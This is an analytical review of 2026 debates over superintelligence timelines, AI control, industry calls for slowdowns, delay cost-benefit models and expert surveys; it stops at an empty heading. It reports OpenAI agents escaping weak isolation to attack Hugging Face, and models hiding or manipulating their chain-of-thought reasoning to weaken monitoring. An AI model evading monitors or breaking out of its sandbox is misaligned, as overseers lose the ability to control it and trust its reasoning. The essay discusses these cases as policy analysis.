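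Figures like these count people who use AI only occasionally. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used it. An American Medical Association survey found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Alexander replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from a single session with a chatbot.

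Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about the economy as a whole, although these numbers are now old. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens disputes their adoption measures and historical comparisons but concedes that they are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035.

But Alexander's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, and slow adoption elsewhere would not hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they have less to say about two of the three.

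### How fast AI can learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, played chess against itself and within hours could play better than any human. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but that has taken more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss delays that arise because developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and because people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays whenever AI has to go beyond existing human knowledge, because testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people.

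Alexander points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He concludes that the delay mostly reflects how much data today's AI needs, and he sees no reason why future AI should need more data than a person does.

He is probably right about learning, but a car company also has to show that its cars are safe. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. If a company's cars were exactly that dangerous, the probability of their covering *m* million miles without a death would be:

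P(no deaths) = e^(−m/100)

Self-driving cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need to drive its cars roughly that far without a death before it could be 95% confident that they were safer than human drivers. An AI that learned to drive in an afternoon would need just as many test miles, unless regulators accepted some other kind of evidence. However, a company can test new AI training methods on its own computers, so this limit affects self-driving cars and medicine much more than AI research.

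Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. They also worry that researchers neglect unfashionable ideas, as they did for decades with neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Alexander agrees that the change would be continuous, but continuous change can still be extremely fast. They disagree about how fast it would be, which depends more on the returns to research and the supply of chips than on anything in the essay.

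### Whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They object to ranking animals, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence that nobody can properly define or measure. They think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more. People today have far more power than their Stone Age ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, and AI could be another such tool.

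Alexander replies that size has no single definition either. Nobody can say whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. This is a good answer because researchers can compare AI with the best humans task by task without a universal scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about power. An AI that knew more chemistry than any chemist would still need a laboratory, materials and permission to run experiments. Alexander expects superintelligence to overcome such obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape, but this assumes that greater intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive.

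Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will be unable to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A chess computer benefits from calculating millions of positions, but much of the error in a forecast comes from chance, which no amount of calculation can remove. They think good teams of forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible.

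Alexander sees no reason for the limit on forecasting to be at the human level, particularly since methods have improved greatly since the 1980s, though he admits it could be anywhere, including where people are now. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology does not fix human ability and that AI itself will make human forecasters better. That makes their prediction easier to satisfy, because a team that can use the best AI will rarely lose to it. Their original comparison, in which people had only "simple automated tools", is a fairer test.

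### Control without alignment

The essay's argument about safety is largely separate from its argument about the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI even if they have not aligned it. Developers can audit a system before releasing it, monitor it while it runs, and give it access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call "least privilege". They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In the guide, they say that controlling AI does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

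They have a related reason not to rely on alignment to prevent misuse. A model that writes an email often has no information about whether the user will send it to a colleague or to a fraud victim. Email filters and browser protections can still catch the fraud later.

Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to the human level, because it gives people time to find something better. He doubts it would work on a far more capable system that was trying to defeat it. Ordinary cybersecurity teams assume that their own software is not plotting against them. Spy agencies cannot assume this about their staff, so they have to worry about loyalty however good their security is.

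The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for Alexander's view of how hard control is than for Narayanan and Kapoor's. OpenAI's agents got out because the company had not isolated them properly, and better use of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have stopped them. But if control is not particularly hard, OpenAI should have managed it.

They also disagree about how governments should treat catastrophes that might turn out to be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research could show that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category, but not nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether one will happen.

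Alexander objects that estimates of nuclear war also rest on judgment. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He recalls that in early 2020 many people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. The asteroid example doesn't support waiting either, since astronomers responded to a small risk by measuring it more carefully.

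Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority. They mainly oppose drastic measures such as restricting who can have advanced AI, which they think would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with surprises. Alexander's last objection is that people should start preparing now even if the crisis is 25 or 50 years away, as earlier generations should have done for climate change.

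### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor now give much more attention to recursive self-improvement. In their September 2025 guide, they explained that they rarely discussed it because an AI could not remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

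In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a non-profit that will study what limits AI's effects on society. STABL's first research question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. Kapoor et al. expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

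In a 2026 note about Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI now does, Narayanan allows that AI may soon overcome its limits in creativity and judgment, but he still thinks people are too quick to infer an intelligence explosion from automated tasks. AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people the hard-to-specify work in between. He also notes that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone gets similar ideas from similar models.

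Software companies are a useful precedent for most offices, but METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against applying that precedent to AI companies. Salvaggio (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the results came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. These are reasons to want an independent check, but the right number cannot be inferred from them.

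Narayanan accepts that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, could end people's control. He thinks such a loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. This is a significant concession, because he had argued that the pace of development matters much less than how people deploy AI.

### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three *AI 2027* authors. They agreed on eleven points. The most important points are about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such an AI could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

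The *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, or shortly before. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the world would not be normal and their view would have failed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is likely by about 2035. On the *AI 2027* team, the median forecasts for its arrival at the time were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They thought that no laboratory could build strong AGI just by scaling up language models, because such a system would have to learn from the real world.

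Both teams thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics.

The two teams also agree on many policies. Both say alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep today's systems from controlling anything critical on their own. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both think rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, though only one team expects it to produce superintelligence.

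### Doubts about current methods

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are often grouped with Narayanan and Kapoor, but their doubts are about the methods behind today's AI, which they think cannot lead to superintelligence, however eagerly people adopt the technology.

LeCun argues that a language model learns to predict text without learning enough about how the physical world works to plan in it. He has estimated that a four-year-old child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He also argues that mistakes accumulate. Suppose each step of an answer has a probability *e* of going wrong, the mistakes are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. The probability that an answer with *n* steps is correct is then:

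P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-step answer has less than a 1% chance.

Marcus argued in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks work well on examples similar to their training data but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules.

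The results of 2026 are a bigger problem for these arguments than for Narayanan and Kapoor's. One wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, yet Williams reports that AI produced a computer-checked proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, before another, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November. LeCun's formula doesn't allow for an AI finding and correcting its own mistakes. Marcus can fairly reply that a proof checker is a symbolic system, so these results partly support the combination he recommends. Success in mathematics is also only weak evidence about robots and other physical work, where LeCun's argument is strongest.

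Current AI also has trouble learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that this makes it less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and assume that it could automate all office work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Both can be true if AI research can supply the missing abilities, so a weakness in today's models is a reason to expect longer timelines only if it is likely to last.

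### Erdil's longer timeline

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. That is much later than Kokotajlo's forecast but much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Erdil thinks the effects could still be large, and he gives even odds of explosive economic growth.

He is most doubtful about the software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself without more chips. He thinks there is too little evidence that such self-improvement could last long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. METR's finding about Anthropic should raise the probability of this somewhat, but it is not conclusive while people still do much of the research there.

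Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts in an episode released on November 27, 2026. The host, Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), had expected a debate but found that they agreed much more than he had thought. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, though in the conversation Erdil gives a range of 10–20% over the next three years.

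Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. He says people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless AI companies slow down substantially, and he corrected Patel's suggestion that he thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years.

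Both men thought the difference between their probabilities was not huge. Either probability would justify a serious plan for how AI might transform the world, and they agreed that no adequate plan exists. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how well AI would treat people once it greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of current models is good evidence about that.

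Their predictions for 2027 are easier to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

### Scepticism about speed and scale

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism", and he also counts Narayanan and Steven Pinker as responsible sceptics. They do not dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, predict that deep learning is about to fail, or assume that the human mind works in some mysterious way that no machine could copy. One of their reasons for doubt is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and superintelligence within a few years would mean the largest and fastest transformation in human history. That is a reasonable starting point, but it becomes weaker as specific evidence comes in, and a lot came in during 2026.

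Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that even the best of them are only about speed and scale. The second point is true of Erdil, who expects full automation eventually, and of LeCun, who is trying to build human-level AI by a different method. It is only partly true of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also disagree about the outcome. They think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but they expect people to remain in charge of it.

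Williams concludes that sceptics have to allow that the people they doubt might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the first point, since they say their own thesis might be wrong. But they resist drastic policies, which could do real harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their disagreement with *AI 2027* is therefore partly about which mistake would be worse.

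## The view that superintelligence is near and could go either way

Many leaders of the largest American AI companies expect superintelligence within a few years. They think it could bring enormous benefits or end in catastrophe. In 2026 several of them concluded that the industry should slow down, though very few want it to stop.

### What the company leaders want

Amodei set out the dangers in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion to his optimistic *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to use it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings. The remedies were fairly mild. According to Semafor's *Anthropic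 CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wanted controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and rules that make companies more open about their models, but he did not propose a slowdown.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research, but did not say when anyone should slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

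OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further on September 6, writing in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He worries that nobody can be sure how an AI will behave in situations unlike its training. OpenAI's main check has been to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company tries not to reward or punish this text in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. But Pachocki reports that the check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

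Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement, because he believes it could not stay at the frontier otherwise. He thinks the strongest argument for moving quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI.

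Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also called for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers much more, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

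His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call, and Axios later named Altman, Hassabis and Musk among its backers. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

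In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. One proposal is a speed limit on self-improvement, under which a company might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

| Text | What the writers ask for | What they do not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | Chip controls, safety research, openness rules | A slowdown |
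| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | International work on tools for slowing automated AI research | An immediate slowdown |
| Pachocki, September | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety standards; international coordination | An end to work on self-improvement |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside companies, agreed limits on pace, talks with authoritarian governments | A halt to training or technical progress |
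| Amodei, November | Laws on risk assessment, testing, evaluators and pace, with government power to block risky training | A general pause |

### How both extremes can be likely

Someone can consistently expect cures for most diseases and take extinction seriously if they think middling outcomes are unlikely. They might, for example, put a very good outcome at 70%, a catastrophe at 25% and everything in between at 5%. One reason to think middling outcomes are unlikely is that an AI able to fit a century of medical progress into a decade would also be able to do enormous harm, so greater ability could make both extremes more likely.

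The probability of an outcome between doom and abundance may be higher than that. A superintelligence might obey its owners and leave most other people powerless, or hospitals and factories might take decades to make full use of it. Anyone who thinks these outcomes are likely has to lower their probability of doom, abundance or both.

Amodei also rejects the idea that catastrophe has a fixed probability, as if building AI meant rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do. Suppose catastrophe is 5% likely if they are careful and 40% likely if they race, and that they are equally likely to do either. The overall probability is 22.5%, but a government choosing between the two courses mainly needs to know that being careful lowers the risk by 35 percentage points.

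The weak point in this reasoning is the 5%. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint about the January essay, in which Amodei answered the theory of instrumental convergence partly by writing that people who don't build AI systems every day put too much trust in neat stories. Haggstrom replies that if laboratory experience shows why the theory is wrong, Amodei should explain how.

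### What a year of delay costs

A slowdown has a price, because any benefits arrive later. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all those deaths the moment it arrived, unless it killed everyone. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay costs 60 million lives, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million on average. The delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by:

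60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points

This slightly overstates the reduction needed. If superintelligence is going to kill everyone anyway, the people who die during the delay would not have lived long without it. Allowing for that gives:

reduction needed = 0.73 points × (1 − risk remaining after the delay)

Other assumptions change the answer more.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
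|---|---|
| One-year delay, almost no risk remaining | 0.73 points |
| The same, but a 20% risk remains | 0.59 points |
| Superintelligence prevents only half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| It prevents early deaths, but people still have normal lifespans | 0.27 points |
| Future people count too, and there would be nine for each person alive now | 0.07 points |
| Ten-year delay | 7.3 points |

The fourth row counts years of life instead of lives. It assumes that people who die in a given year would otherwise have lived another 15 years, compared with 40 for the average person alive.

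These thresholds are mostly low, but whether safety work can meet them depends on the initial risk. On the first row's assumptions, a year of alignment work would have to remove only about a fifteenth of a 10% risk, but nearly three-quarters of a 1% risk. If the risk is 0.5%, no amount of safety work could justify the wait. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days would have to cut the risk by 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points each time. But a delay does not automatically reduce risk, and could even raise it if careful companies slow down while careless ones catch up.

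### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher whose 2014 book made superintelligence a familiar worry has now made the most detailed case for building it soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Everyone alive today will die without it, so they might reasonably accept a large risk for the chance of a much longer life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy if:

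(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence raised the average to only 60 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is typically less than ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. He favours an early launch if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon falls far enough, or very slowly, because waiting gains little. The best delay is somewhat longer for people who dislike gambling with their lives.

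Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful late in development. Once developers have a system capable of AGI, they can test that system and use it to help with safety research, which should progress unusually fast in the first few months. He would often favor moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gives a similar reason why he would slow down now but would not have in 2023.

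One of Bostrom's assumptions overstates the harm of short delays. His basic model gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. With 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths in the first year. He also cites the real figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is lower because most people alive are still fairly young.

The death rate used can change whether waiting is better than launching immediately. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of safety work would reduce it by 2 points, to 18%. At the real death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.6 points, so waiting is clearly better. At Bostrom's rate, the threshold is 2.05 points, so launching immediately looks slightly better.

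*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers only people who are alive now. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not endorse this as the correct stance all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible one. Haggstrom objects that many people care about future generations, and that few would accept a serious risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. But people's interests differ, and Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

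### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Anthropic has itself argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else. It considers computing power the most important ingredient of the best models, and says export controls have helped democracies keep their lead in it. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that Amodei called in June for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. His September proposal seems to conflict with the goal of keeping democracies ahead if China would overtake a slower United States.

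A side that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead before it falls behind. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs. China catches up after twelve months, during which the American companies have made six months of progress and gained six extra months for safety work. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants without falling behind, they would need a lead that long or some way of slowing China too.

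Amodei therefore wants to keep the export controls and also seek an agreement with China. The two may work against each other, since the controls are meant to keep China behind and an agreement needs China's cooperation. But a lead is worth much less if whoever holds it cannot control what they build. Pachocki says racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once people take the danger seriously.

China and the United States have taken small steps toward cooperating on AI. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. Neither step limits how fast either country develops AI.

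### The White House and regulatory capture

The Trump administration has so far relied on companies to regulate themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws. Its title is a little misleading, because on the same day Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

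Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But according to Axios, he called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies are shaping the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but training a frontier model already takes so much money that audits would add fairly little to the cost of entry. A limit on pace is a bigger concern because it could keep the current leaders in front. Amodei even presents it as a benefit that developers could do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

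The effect depends on how governments write the limit. A limit that applied only above a certain level of ability would hold back the leaders first and give other companies time to catch up, while one that slowed every company equally would keep the current leaders ahead. Sacks has found a real problem, but it is a better reason to design the limit carefully than to have no limit.

### Should they stop building?

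Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) recounts that Amodei published his essay in September, days after Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Because of the timing, he directly faced the question of why company leaders carry on if they believe their own warnings.

Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build it safely. He also believes a careful company can improve its rivals' practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice. He admits that this strategy works best for a leading company and that its lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible,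 but doesn't explain what evidence would persuade it.

Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's good influence outweighs the acceleration. The accord supported outside evaluators less than three weeks after Anthropic committed to them, which is some evidence for Amodei's theory. But the Hugging Face attack was probably at least as important a reason for that support.

His answer is also a much better argument for one company than for all of them together. Each can say that its rivals would continue without it, so they all continue. Pachocki acknowledges nearly the same problem when he writes that OpenAI has to pursue self-improvement to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating the research may not be the right collective choice.

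*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. If such a treaty worked, companies could no longer justify continuing development by pointing to their rivals. Amodei would still object that a halt would sacrifice great benefits and that careful developers don't need one.

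### A plan to wait until 2040

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has proposed a much longer delay than Amodei's. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes what the group calls Plan A. The group thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that people will lose control of it if the race continues. Even if companies did align the AI, a tiny group of people might end up controlling everyone else.

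*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. It describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

The plan has three main parts:

- The two countries would control the supply of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that this is feasible because few companies design the chips, few factories make them, and most existing ones are in giant data centres.
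- All AI research would be public. Governments could then check what companies were doing, and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders.
- Each country would be able to disable the other's AI, an arrangement the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from China telling them to continue.

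Plan A delays superintelligence, but it would still make the 2030s far more disruptive than the gradual view predicts. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the serious objection that if the deal collapsed after the world had spent years accumulating chips, the intelligence explosion could be much faster than if nobody had delayed it. That matters little to someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone. But if the risk without a deal is only 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal.

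Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to solve this problem, because a country that broke the deal would lose its data centres. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks it could instead cause a crisis, because a government that feared losing its data centres might attack first or seize the other side's, perhaps after a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. His doubts are mainly about the politics, since he accepts that cooperation with China is possible and that large data centres are relatively easy to observe.

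If only present lives count, a ten-year delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points to be justified. The AI Futures Project thinks the current race is far more dangerous than that, so by its estimates the plan could easily be justified. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could justify the plan only by also giving weight to future generations, or to the danger that a few people use superintelligence to take permanent control.

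## What surveys of researchers and forecasters find

Most of the people quoted so far chose to speak publicly about superintelligence, and many have strong views. Surveys also reach people who would never have published a forecast. In 2026, the typical expert on the largest panel expected AGI around the middle of the century and gave AI a small but serious chance of causing a catastrophe. A group of AI safety leaders expected AGI about 17 years sooner. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023, asking researchers nearly the same question in two ways produced dates 69 years apart.

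### Timelines from the LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of roughly monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's expert members as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

In Wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panel about AGI, defined as a system on general sale that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year in which they would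 expect this agreement if it happened.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will arrive this century and, assuming it does, a date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a date of 2047. A news report that shortened this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the conditional probability of AGI by a given year by 80% gives the probability without that assumption.

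| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the overall figure passes 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Even so, by this estimate the typical LEAP expert is far from expecting superintelligence, a higher milestone than AGI, by the end of 2030.

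The panel's short-term forecasts were also cautious. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

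LEAP is especially useful for tracking changes in opinion because the institute can ask the same people the same question again. In Waves 1 and 8, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

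| Repeat respondents | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Since these are the same people, the rise cannot come from new members with different opinions. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, though, which cannot be seen in the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The most common view among superforecasters changed from AI as a technology of the decade to AI as a technology of the century.

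In the full Wave 8 sample, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 but no higher by 2040, and a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10. Level 8 was the most likely single level, and someone with the gradual view would probably choose it, since Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. The panel therefore leans towards the gradual view but considers something much bigger equally likely.

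### Votes and probabilities

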